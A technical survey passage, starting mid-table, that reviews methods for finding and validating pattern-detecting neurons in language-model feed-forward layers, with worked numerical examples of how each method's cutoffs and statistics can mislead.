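| Previous-token | Fire when the token before has a certain property, such as containing a comma | Layers 5 to 7 |
| Syntax | Fire on negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
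| Prediction | Make a set of related next tokens more likely | Second half, increasingly toward the end |
| Suppression | Make a set of related next tokens less likely | The very end |

Position neurons are the clearest exception to the inference from sparse firing to pattern detection. Voita and colleagues found some in OPT that fire in regularly repeating ranges of positions and others that fire only before or after a certain position. A neuron that fires only on the first 200 tokens of a 2,048-token text has an activation frequency of about 10 percent, so it can look quite selective even though the text's content doesn't affect it. Because texts often begin with titles and dates, someone who read the examples that activate it most strongly might mistake it for a title detector.

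Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without explicit information about position, and it still developed many strongly positional neurons, though none with the regularly repeating ranges. They argue that these neurons don't fit the view of feed-forward layers as memories for text patterns, since no text pattern triggers them and their output vectors don't seem to favor any meaningful set of next tokens.

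Other selective neurons respond to something the model has inferred from the text. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require the model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represent the step from city to state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. The question need not name the state, so a search for shared words could miss what these neurons respond to.

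Prediction and suppression neurons are easier to understand from the text that comes next than from the text before it. One neuron in GPT2-medium predicts years by making numbers between 1700 and 2050 more likely. The preceding words must contain some clue, but "born in", "the summer of" and "copyright" have little in common except that a year may follow. Suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and so keep the model from being overconfident.

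Geva and colleagues found a similar change with depth. For each neuron, they compared the token ranked highest by its output vector with the token that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the share of matches rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess.

This may explain the peaked late layers of XGLM. If their most active neurons are mainly prediction neurons, that would explain why Bhattacharya and Bojar found the late detector sublayers more language-specific, because the next token usually differs between languages even when the meaning is the same. One could test this by checking whether the next token explains the peaks in those layers better than the preceding text does.

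## How are detector neurons located?

The statistics of a whole layer don't show which of its neurons detect a pattern, so researchers have to search neuron by neuron. Some start with a neuron and look for what makes it fire. Others start with a pattern, such as French text or passive verbs, and look for neurons that respond to it. Most methods require running the model on a large sample of text, but some recent ones work almost entirely from the weights. Each method is better at finding detectors for certain kinds of patterns, so a neuron that one method misses may be easy to find with another.

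### Counting which tokens make a neuron fire

The rule that Voita and colleagues use for token detectors is one of the strictest. They ran OPT on over five million tokens, recorded when each neuron fired, and applied three steps:

1. Keep a neuron if one to five different tokens account for at least 95 percent of its firings.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95 percent of the time.
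3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95 percent of its firings.

Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times: 690 times on "weather", 290 times on "Weather" and 20 times on other words. The first two tokens account for 98 percent of its firings. If the sample contains 700 uses of "weather" and 300 of "Weather", the neuron fires on 98.6 and 96.7 percent of them, so it passes. If the sample instead contains 2,000 uses of "weather", the neuron fires on only 34.5 percent of them. Step 2 then removes "weather", and "Weather" alone accounts for only 29 percent of the firings, so the neuron fails. It presumably needs something else in the context before it fires on "weather", so it may still detect something narrower, but the rule isn't enough to identify it.

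The search takes little compute because it only checks whether each neuron fired. Voita and colleagues loaded one layer at a time, so a single GPU was enough even for the 66-billion-parameter model. But the rule depends on the exact zeros of ReLU and ignores the size of activations. A neuron with an activation of 10 on "weather" and 0.01 on a thousand other words would not count as a detector, although its weak firings hardly affect the output.

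Voita and colleagues also searched for neurons that detect sequences of three tokens (trigrams), allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams the neurons covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. This version of the rule is easier to pass because many trigrams occur only once in a sample of this size. A neuron that fires only 40 times, on 40 trigrams that each occur once, passes even if the trigrams have nothing in common. A neuron could also pass as a token detector by luck if it fired only a few times, since the published rule sets no minimum number of firings.

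### Ranking the most active neurons

XGLM uses GELU, so there are few exact zeros to count. In their 2023 study of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Bhattacharya and Bojar ranked neurons by activation instead. They used Czech sentences and their English translations, so that the meaning would be similar in both languages:

1. Feed in every prefix of every sentence and record each neuron's activation.
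2. For each prefix and layer, list the 10 neurons with the highest activations. Do the same with the top 100.
3. For each language and layer, count the different neurons that appear on at least one list.
4. Count how many of these neurons appear for both languages and how many for only one.

For the "Europol" sentence in layer 1, Bhattacharya and Bojar show only the top neuron for each prefix. These are neurons 2149 and 3424 for English and neurons 2149, 3942 and 200 for Czech, so only neuron 2149 appears in both lists.

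| What they counted | Change across the 24 layers |
|---|---|
| Different neurons in the top 10, each language | Rises from layer 1 to 4, falls from layer 19 to 24 |
| Different neurons in the top 100, each language | No clear pattern |
| Top-10 neurons that both languages share | Same as the top 10 for each language |
| Top-10 neurons for Czech only | Lower in the middle layers |
| Top-10 neurons for English only | No drop in the middle layers |

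Bhattacharya and Bojar suspect that the top-100 lists show no pattern because they include many neurons with tiny activations that recur across many prefixes. English prefixes also yielded considerably more neurons than Czech prefixes did. They attribute this to the training data, which had about 93 times as many English tokens as Czech ones (804 billion versus 8.6 billion).

They conjecture from the top-10 counts that having few different neurons indicates shallow processing, while having many indicates semantic processing. They say this hypothesis needs extensive further experiments.

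The counts are a poor test of the conjecture because every prefix contributes exactly ten neurons, however many are active. They measure how much the lists change from one prefix to the next. If every list contains the same ten neurons, the count is 10, the lowest possible, and their presence doesn't distinguish one prefix from another. A layer full of single-word detectors would have a high count, because each new word would bring different neurons to the top. If shallow processing means detecting particular words, the conjecture may have the relationship backwards.

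The counts of neurons that appear for only one language also need a baseline. Suppose a neuron has no language preference and has an independent 50 percent chance of appearing on at least one list in each of English and Czech. It then has a 25 percent chance of appearing for English only and the same chance of appearing for Czech only. Splitting the English sentences into two random halves would show how many neurons seem specific to one half by chance.

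Their other experiment provides better evidence. They trained linear classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prefix was English or Czech, and counted how many neurons in each layer reached various levels of accuracy. The layer nearest the input had the most neurons at levels below 80 percent, and the count rose again in the last few layers at levels above 70 percent. They therefore concluded that the layers near the input and output are the most language-specific. The experiment still doesn't show what the neurons respond to. A neuron that fires on common English words such as "the" and "of" could identify many English prefixes without representing English as such. Bhattacharya and Bojar acknowledge that the cues behind the activations are hard to interpret, and that they tested only one model and one pair of languages.

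### Training a classifier on a few neurons

The sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues extend this approach to any pattern for which a researcher can collect labeled examples. In 2023 they searched for over 100 such patterns:

1. Collect text in which each example is labeled, for instance as a passive verb or not.
2. Record the activations of one layer on these examples.
3. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
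4. Train a classifier that uses only k of these neurons, and test it on new examples.

With k = 1, the search finds the single neuron that best identifies the pattern. With larger k, it can find patterns that several neurons represent together, but it becomes harder because there are so many possible sets. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion sets of three. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an optimization algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best set among the neurons that remain after step 3. For larger k, they trained a classifier on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k neurons were left.

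They judge a probe by three numbers. Precision is the share of the examples it flags that really have the pattern, recall is the share of examples with the pattern that it flags, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

When a neuron matches a label imperfectly, precision and recall help show what it responds to instead. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in Pythia 6.9B that fires on all passive verbs also fires on neighboring prepositions and some other participles. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. Another neuron in the same model fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

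These numbers depend heavily on which examples without the pattern the researcher chooses. If the researcher compares politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician detector. A neuron that responds to anything political will also look like a politician detector if the dataset contains only names.

When a pattern is rare, a neuron can score well as its detector and still fire mostly on other things. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron fires on 98 percent of title tokens and on 0.2 percent of all others. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99.8 percent. If only one token in 1,000 of ordinary text belongs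 to a title, then in 100,000 tokens the neuron fires correctly on 98 and falsely on about 200, and its precision falls to 33 percent.

For properties of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's activation over the passage. The probe then can't distinguish a neuron that fires on all French words from one that fires only on French nouns.

A probe with k neurons is also ambiguous. If three neurons together identify athletes and no single one does, the model may be combining neurons that each have many meanings, or each neuron may respond to a different sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athletes. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything about one sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

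Probes are fast, and the same labeled dataset can be used for many models. However, a probe finds only patterns that someone thought to label. It can also miss useful neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe designed to use as few neurons as possible will leave one out.

### Mutual information with position

Labels can have more than two values. To find neurons that respond to a token's position, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between position and firing. If fₚ is the share of texts in which a neuron fires at position p, and f is its average over all T positions, this is

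I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ ln(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) ln((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

If the neuron fires equally often at every position, all the logarithms are zero, so I is zero. If it always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second, I is ln 2, or 0.69. If it fires on 70 percent of tokens in the first half and 30 percent in the second, I is 0.08. With 60 and 40 percent, I is 0.02.

The cutoff of 0.05 that Voita and colleagues used for positional neurons automatically excludes neurons that fire rarely. Knowing the position can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, so I is at most the entropy of the neuron's firing:

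I ≤ −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

The right-hand side is 0.69 for f = 50 percent, 0.056 for 1 percent and 0.05 for about 0.9 percent. A neuron that fires on fewer than 0.9 percent of tokens therefore can't pass, even if position determines its firing completely. In texts of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that fires at exactly the first 17 positions scores 0.048 and fails, while one that fires at exactly the first 18 scores just over 0.05 and passes. (Voita and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms. With base 2, the limit would be about 0.6 percent.)

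Dividing I by its upper limit would fix this, since both neurons would then score 1. The sample also needs to be large enough, because with n texts, chance raises the estimate by about 1/(2n). This is negligible for 1,000 texts, but for 10 texts it equals the cutoff of 0.05.

### Searching for language neurons

Several recent methods look for neurons that respond to one language. One of them treats each neuron as a classifier, without any training. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) builds on a version that Kojima and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks labeled sentences by a neuron's activation and calculates the average precision. For example, if the target language is German, the ranking might be German, English, German, French, Czech. Precision is the share of sentences so far that are German, which is 1/1 at the first German sentence and 2/3 at the second. The average precision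 is therefore (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* uses 1,000 sentences in each of five languages, so a neuron unrelated to the target language would score about 0.2. Kojima and colleagues select the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, since a neuron whose activity drops on German text also carries information about the language. The neurons most strongly linked to a language tend to be in the first and last layers, which agrees with Bhattacharya and Bojar's classifier results for XGLM.

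Another widely used measure is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the steps:

1. For each language, find the share of tokens on which the neuron's value is above zero.
2. Divide these shares by their sum and compute the entropy.
3. Select the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.
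4. Assign each selected neuron to its languages, ignoring any share below the 95th percentile of all shares in the model.

With five languages, a neuron that fires equally often in all of them has an entropy of 2.32 bits. A neuron that fires on 40 percent of tokens in both Spanish and Portuguese, and never in the other three languages, has an entropy of 1 bit. If this is among the lowest 1 percent, the neuron counts as specific to both languages. The minimum share in step 4 excludes neurons that rarely fire, but it also excludes detectors of single German words, because no single word makes up a large share of German text.

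LAPE only measures how often a neuron's activation is above zero. If a neuron's activation is always near 0.1 on English text and near 2 on German text, it is above zero 100 percent of the time in both languages, so LAPE detects no preference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole distributions of activations, using 100,000 tokens per language. It selects a neuron if the neuron's distributions for one group of languages barely overlap with those for the rest. This method would find the neuron above, because its English and German distributions wouldn't overlap at all.

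All three methods use a cutoff set relative to the other neurons: the top and bottom 1,000, the lowest 1 percent, or a percentile of the overlaps. They would therefore list language neurons even for a model that had none, so the length of the list is not evidence of how many exist.

### Ranking by kurtosis

A neuron can respond to a language without affecting what the model writes in it. Le and Li designed CRANE to find neurons that matter for the output. They applied it to Llama 2 7B in English, Chinese and Vietnamese:

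1. For each text, divide the model's output score among the neurons according to how much each contributed. The method they use, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backward from the output and keeps the total the same from layer to layer.
2. Add up each neuron's share over the tokens, to get one relevance score per text.
3. For each language, compute the kurtosis of the neuron's relevance scores across texts, and normalize it within each layer.
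4. Select neurons with high kurtosis for the target language.
5. Set the selected neurons to zero and measure how the model's performance changes in each language.

Le and Li reason that a neuron a language depends on will have more concentrated or heavier-tailed relevance scores in that language. But kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme scores, not when all the scores are high. If one neuron's relevance is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 over 1,000 Vietnamese texts, its kurtosis is 1.8. If another neuron's relevance is 1 on one of those texts and 0 on the other 999, its kurtosis is 998. Step 4 would favor the second neuron, although the first matters for every Vietnamese text and the second may respond to a rare topic.

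Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidates, and rely on step 5 to confirm them. On multiple-choice tests, setting the Vietnamese neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 37.2 to 22.3 percent in Vietnamese, but also from 45.8 to 35.2 percent in English. Setting the Chinese neurons to zero lowered accuracy in Chinese by 1.6 points, less than for a random set of the same size (3.1 points), and harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese. It had a clearer effect on open-ended answers, where the average score for Chinese fell from 2.4 to 1.5 out of 10. The kurtosis ranking may therefore work for some languages and tasks, but it doesn't reliably find the neurons that a model depends on for a given language.

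Arora and colleagues also work backward from the output, but for one specific choice, such as between "is" and "are". They estimate each neuron's contribution to that choice using gradients, which show how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. This requires no extra training and finds neurons anywhere in the model. However, a neuron's contribution to one choice doesn't show what else makes it fire.

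### Turning examples into a description

Once a search has found a promising neuron, someone still has to describe what it responds to. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this by trimming and varying the texts that activate a neuron most:

1. Take ten of the neuron's strongest examples, each 1,024 tokens long, and find the token in each with the highest activation.
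2. Cut away everything else, then put back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank to see how much the activation falls. Tokens that cause a large drop are important.
4. Ask another language model for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that leave at least half of the activation.
5. Combine the results into a graph that shows which tokens the neuron fires on and which tokens must come before them.

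One graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" when certain words come before it. The graph is a set of rules that predict when the neuron will fire on new text, so researchers can measure how accurate the description is.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 feed-forward neurons in a six-layer model. This took about 48 hours on one modest GPU, or about nine seconds per neuron. They tested each graph on ten more of the neuron's strongest examples and counted the neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. They compared the graphs with two simple lists. The token list predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it before, and the sequence list also requires the same five preceding tokens.

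| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token list F1 | Sequence list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs are better than both lists in every layer, but they get much worse with depth. Neurons in later layers depend on more context and respond to ideas that many different words can express, whereas the graphs can only match exact tokens. One neuron in the fifth layer activates only when the text contains "category: reptiles" and, at a varying distance earlier, the ending "idae", as in the scientific name for geckos.

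Even the scores for early layers are probably optimistic. Foote and colleagues chose a model with an activation function (SoLU) that makes neurons more likely to have a single meaning. They also took their test texts from the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, so the scores don't show whether the graph explains the neuron's weaker activations. Trimming can change what the model does, because it moves the important token close to the start of the text, where activations are often unusual.

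A computer can search and compare graphs more easily than written descriptions. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same tokens appear as both context and triggers, and found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences, whatever the tokens are. They also compared all the graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behavior, including one pair with identical graphs in the second and fifth layers. Some graphs have separate parts, which is a sign that the neuron has several meanings. One of these neurons responds to unrelated phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish.

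### Reading the output weights

All these methods depend on the text sample and may miss a neuron whose pattern is rare in it. Methods that use only the weights avoid this limitation. For example, a neuron's output vector vᵢ shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose the kurtosis of these effects as a sign that a neuron has a single meaning. High vocabulary kurtosis means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest.

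Vocabulary kurtosis was tested on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons in the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B. The test is partly circular, because the concept neurons are known for having clear patterns in the same vocabulary scores.

In a newer OLMo model, vocabulary kurtosis was close to that of a normal distribution before training and rose sharply early on. It was highest in the middle and final layers. Other model families had a similar pattern, but this doesn't show that their early layers have fewer detectors. An early neuron may write information that later layers process further, so its output doesn't have to correspond to a set of next tokens.

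A neuron's output weights also show what it promotes, not what makes it fire. For that, Avrahamy and colleagues apply the same idea to the gate weights gᵢ. Since a neuron can have several meanings, they don't just compute one kurtosis but split each weight vector into parts:

1. Find a reflection of the weight vector that has high vocabulary kurtosis but still points in a similar direction.
2. Save the result as one "channel", and note the tokens with the most extreme scores.
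3. Exclude those tokens and repeat, 50 times in all.

The method, called ROTATE, can explain why a neuron in a gated layer activates both positively and negatively. In Gemma 2 2B, one neuron is positive on technical text about negation and strongly negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One of its gate channels responds to "negative" and another to "until", so the gate opens in both cases. The up-projection determines the sign of the activation, and it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

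To check whether the channels describe real behavior, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write texts that did or didn't match the description. In the main tests, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the non-matching texts for 46 to 71 percent of channels, compared with 17 to 25 percent of random channels and 33 to 49 percent of features from sparse autoencoders. They also gave the language model some of the texts that best matched each channel, so writing the descriptions, unlike finding the channels, required running the model being studied on text.

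A channel's top tokens can be words that do not stand out in the original scores from the neuron's complete weight vector, which makes the channel harder to interpret. The median rank of the top tokens in those scores was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to what randomly chosen tokens would have. The activation tests suggest that many of these channels are real, but the word lists alone would not be convincing evidence.

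ROTATE takes about 6.7 hours on an advanced GPU for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, according to Avrahamy and colleagues. They also report 11 minutes per channel for each group of 5,000 neurons, which would come to about 26 hours per layer for 50 channels. By either figure, ROTATE is much slower than counting firings. Computing the kurtosis of the original output vectors takes far less compute, since it needs one matrix multiplication per layer. Neither approach suits position neurons or others whose function has little to do with the vocabulary, as Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge.

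### Finding context neurons with one text

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights to find neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the general kind of text. Weights alone are not quite enough for this, because a neuron learns about the surrounding text through attention. An attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and the weight of token i is

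exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant the token is. The sum in the denominator depends on the whole text. However, some heads spread their attention widely and pay little attention to what the tokens are, so the sum stays roughly the same from one text to another. Gibson's method takes advantage of this:

1. Choose six such heads and measure their denominators on a single ordinary text, the calibration text.
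2. Treat these values as constants. For every neuron, compute from the weights how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower its input if it appeared nearby.
3. Keep the neurons for which at least 20 tokens have a large effect in either direction.
4. Read the lists of tokens that raise and lower the input the most.

Words such as "colour", "Labour" and "Scotland" raise the input to neuron 704, while "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron fires on British and other Commonwealth English. It did not fire on the calibration text, which is the only text the method uses, so the method can find neurons whose pattern does not appear in that text.

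In 1,000 other texts, the estimated effect of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with their actual effect. The estimates are worse for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". For example, the method consistently underestimates how strongly the Bible activates a neuron for religious text. All the experiments took less than ten minutes on a modest GPU, far less time than any search that requires millions of tokens.

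The method covers only the first layer, and it doesn't work for models that use rotary position embeddings, as most current models do. Some models also have no such neurons in that layer. In Pythia, for example, attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token and its neurons can't respond to context. This is one reason that context neurons can be in the first layer of GPT-2 but only in later layers of Pythia.

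### Which search for which pattern?

The table lists the layers where each method has worked best or where researchers have used it. These layers depend partly on the method, so they do not by themselves show where the patterns are.

| Method | Patterns it suits | Layers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | Single words and short fixed phrases | First half of OPT | Words that count only in some contexts; topics |
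| Top-10 lists | Neurons with the highest activations in a language | All layers of XGLM 1.7B | Selective neurons with modest activations |
| Single-neuron classifiers and average precision | Languages | Strongest near the input and output | Patterns without labels |
| Sparse probes | Any labeled pattern, including those that several neurons share | All; phrases in early layers, kinds of text in middle ones | Redundant neurons; patterns without labels |
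| Mutual information | Position, or any label with many values | All layers of OPT | With a fixed cutoff, neurons that rarely fire |
| LAPE | Languages in which a neuron fires often | All | Neurons that differ only in strength; single words |
| Overlap of distributions | Languages, including differences in strength | All | Neurons that fire on few words of a language |
| CRANE | Rare but large contributions within a language | All layers of Llama 2 7B | Neurons that matter equally for every text |
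| Gradient attribution | Neurons behind one particular answer | All | What else makes the neuron fire |
| Neuron to Graph | Specific tokens after specific context | Best in the first two of six layers | Abstract ideas; weak firings |
| Vocabulary kurtosis and ROTATE | Sets of related words | Middle and late layers | Position and other functions unrelated to vocabulary |
| Calibration text | Topic, dialect and kind of text | First layer of GPT-2 Small | All later layers; models with rotary position embeddings |

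## How can one tell that a located neuron really detects the pattern?

A search for detector neurons yields only candidates, which need further tests to confirm. One can check when a neuron fires on new text or on sentences written to distinguish between explanations. A stronger test is to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

### Precision when the pattern is rare

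The first step is to measure the neuron's precision and recall on text that was not used to find it, counting each firing as a prediction that the pattern is present. Both measures are necessary because a unit that is highly active on everything, as coordinate 1849 seems to be in XGLM, has perfect recall for any pattern but precision no higher than the pattern's frequency.

For rare patterns, precision can be very low even if false firings are uncommon. Suppose a pattern occurs on 1 in 10,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on 99 percent of those tokens and on 0.1 percent of all others. In a million tokens, this gives:

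| | Tokens | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 100 | 99 |
| Without the pattern | 999,900 | 1,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 firings are on the pattern, so precision is 9 percent. A balanced test set would hide this, as with the neuron for titles of scientific papers. In general, if a share p of tokens has the pattern and the neuron fires on a share r of these and a share f of the rest,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

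To reach a precision of 90 percent, this neuron could fire falsely on only about 1 in 91,000 tokens. By the rule of three, showing that the false-firing rate f is this low would require testing about 270,000 tokens that lack the pattern and observing no firings.

A neuron with 9 percent precision can still be useful to the model. If a second neuron has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two fire together on about 98 of the 100 pattern tokens and on only one other token, which gives the pair a precision of 99 percent.

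Counting only strong activations can also raise precision, though it lowers recall. If the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on 80 of 100 pattern tokens and on 10 other tokens, precision is 89 percent and recall is 80 percent.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall test a neuron together with a description of it, so a poor result may just mean that the description is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the dogs and the cat. In the table, overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

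| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two terms the other way around, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

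They then tested 18 scores that researchers use or could use for such descriptions. They took a correct description and either deleted half of its labels at random, which made it too narrow, or added wrong labels, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five reliably fell in both: F1, overlap, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

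Two common methods of checking a neuron's description failed. One looks only at the inputs that activate the neuron most, which amounts to measuring precision, and the other compares those inputs with random ones. Suppose a neuron detects pets, but someone proposes that it detects animals. All the inputs that activate it most contain animals and few random texts do, so the wrong description scores nearly as well as the right one.

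### Recall on newly written text

Recall is easy to measure for a single word, since a computer can find every occurrence. It is harder to measure for a topic. A neuron's own examples can't be used to measure it, because they include only text on which the neuron fired. Sparse autoencoder features, the learned alternative to neurons, have the same problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "words related to coffee" that fired on only "frappuccino" and "arabica" in a list of coffee terms.

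Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for this that needs no description at all:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to write 10 new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study.
4. Report the share on which the feature fires.

In Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to be the reason. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

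The same test would work for neurons, but rare detectors need a larger sample than Tian and colleagues used. They excluded features that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or that stopped firing when the examples were shortened, which left only 2,061 of 10,000 features.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how convincing a wrong interpretation can be. BERT is an older Google model that reads whole sentences at once. The questions from the website Quora that most activated its neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

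Bolukbasi and colleagues found that most of the neurons had a clear pattern in each of four collections of text, but usually not the same one. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. They also tested random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 percent of neurons and 82 percent of random directions, compared with 14 percent of sets of ten randomly chosen sentences.

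They suggest three causes:

- Each collection covers only a small part of the language, so its most extreme sentences in any direction are of a particular kind.
- BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often neighbors that resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron.
- People see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported about one pattern for every two sets of sentences, and another reported more than three for every two.

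These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not feed-forward neurons. By the rotation argument, such coordinates have no special status, so it is less surprising that random directions look just as meaningful. The result shows that a clear pattern among a unit's top ten examples is poor evidence that the unit detects that pattern, and that random directions are a useful control. It doesn't establish whether feed-forward neurons are better than random directions.

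A feed-forward neuron can also respond to several patterns within one collection. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models describe the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, split the description into separate conditions and group similar ones. They found about five groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts depend on how finely the method splits a description. Even after several rounds of improvement, activations predicted from the Llama descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the real ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a description accounts for a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation.

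### The word or its meaning?

A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may seem to mix two unrelated concepts. It may also simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on the feed-forward neurons of nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 words with at least two distinct meanings. They compared a layer's activations for four kinds of sentence pairs. Let W be the extra similarity that comes from sharing a word, and S the extra similarity from sharing a meaning:

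| Pair | Example | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | savings bank, investment bank | base + W + S |
| Same word, different meaning | savings bank, river bank | base + W |
| Different word, same meaning | savings bank, lender | base + S |
| Different word, different meaning | savings bank, violin | base |

In all nine models, pairs with the same word but different meanings were more similar than pairs with the same meaning but different words, so W was larger than S. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between the two middle rows by the difference between the top and bottom rows:

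R = (W − S) / (W + S)

The word's share of the combined effect, W / (W + S), is therefore (1 + R) / 2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so that share fell from about 87 to 65 percent. This fits the shift from wording to meaning that Geva and colleagues described, but the word still accounts for most of the effect in the last layer.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons that fired consistently on one word and less on others. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of these word detectors responded almost equally to both meanings of their word, and only 0.1 percent clearly preferred one. But word form doesn't explain most of the apparent mixing of concepts. When they corrected for it, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the neurons labeled as mixed under a standard score lost that label.

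Some of their other results show why testing on new text matters. Classifiers trained on neurons that preferred one meaning identified the meaning with 91 percent accuracy, but those trained on neurons without a preference reached 42 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing between two meanings. A score below chance can occur when researchers select neurons and test them on the same sentences. The sample was also small, with about ten sentences per meaning and as few as five for some words. With five, about 1.3 percent of neurons with no preference would pass the cutoff for a strong preference by chance, a larger share than Ait Hou and Hwa found in any layer of GPT-2.

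The four kinds of pairs also suggest a simple test for a candidate neuron. A neuron that detects finance should fire on "lender" and not on "river bank", while one that detects the word "bank" should do the reverse.

### Several concepts at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that one neuron can respond to several concepts, each at its own level of activation. They describe a Llama 3.2 3B neuron whose activation on technology news is usually near the middle of a certain range. Technology stories that activate it near the bottom of the range also touch on sports or world news, and those that activate it near the top also touch on business.

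Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, mostly in the next-to-last layer, not feed-forward neurons. Each concept's activations roughly follow a bell curve, which is unsurprising for a coordinate that sums contributions from many neurons and attention outputs. A feed-forward neuron that rarely fires has most of its activations near zero, so the same ranges may not exist for it.

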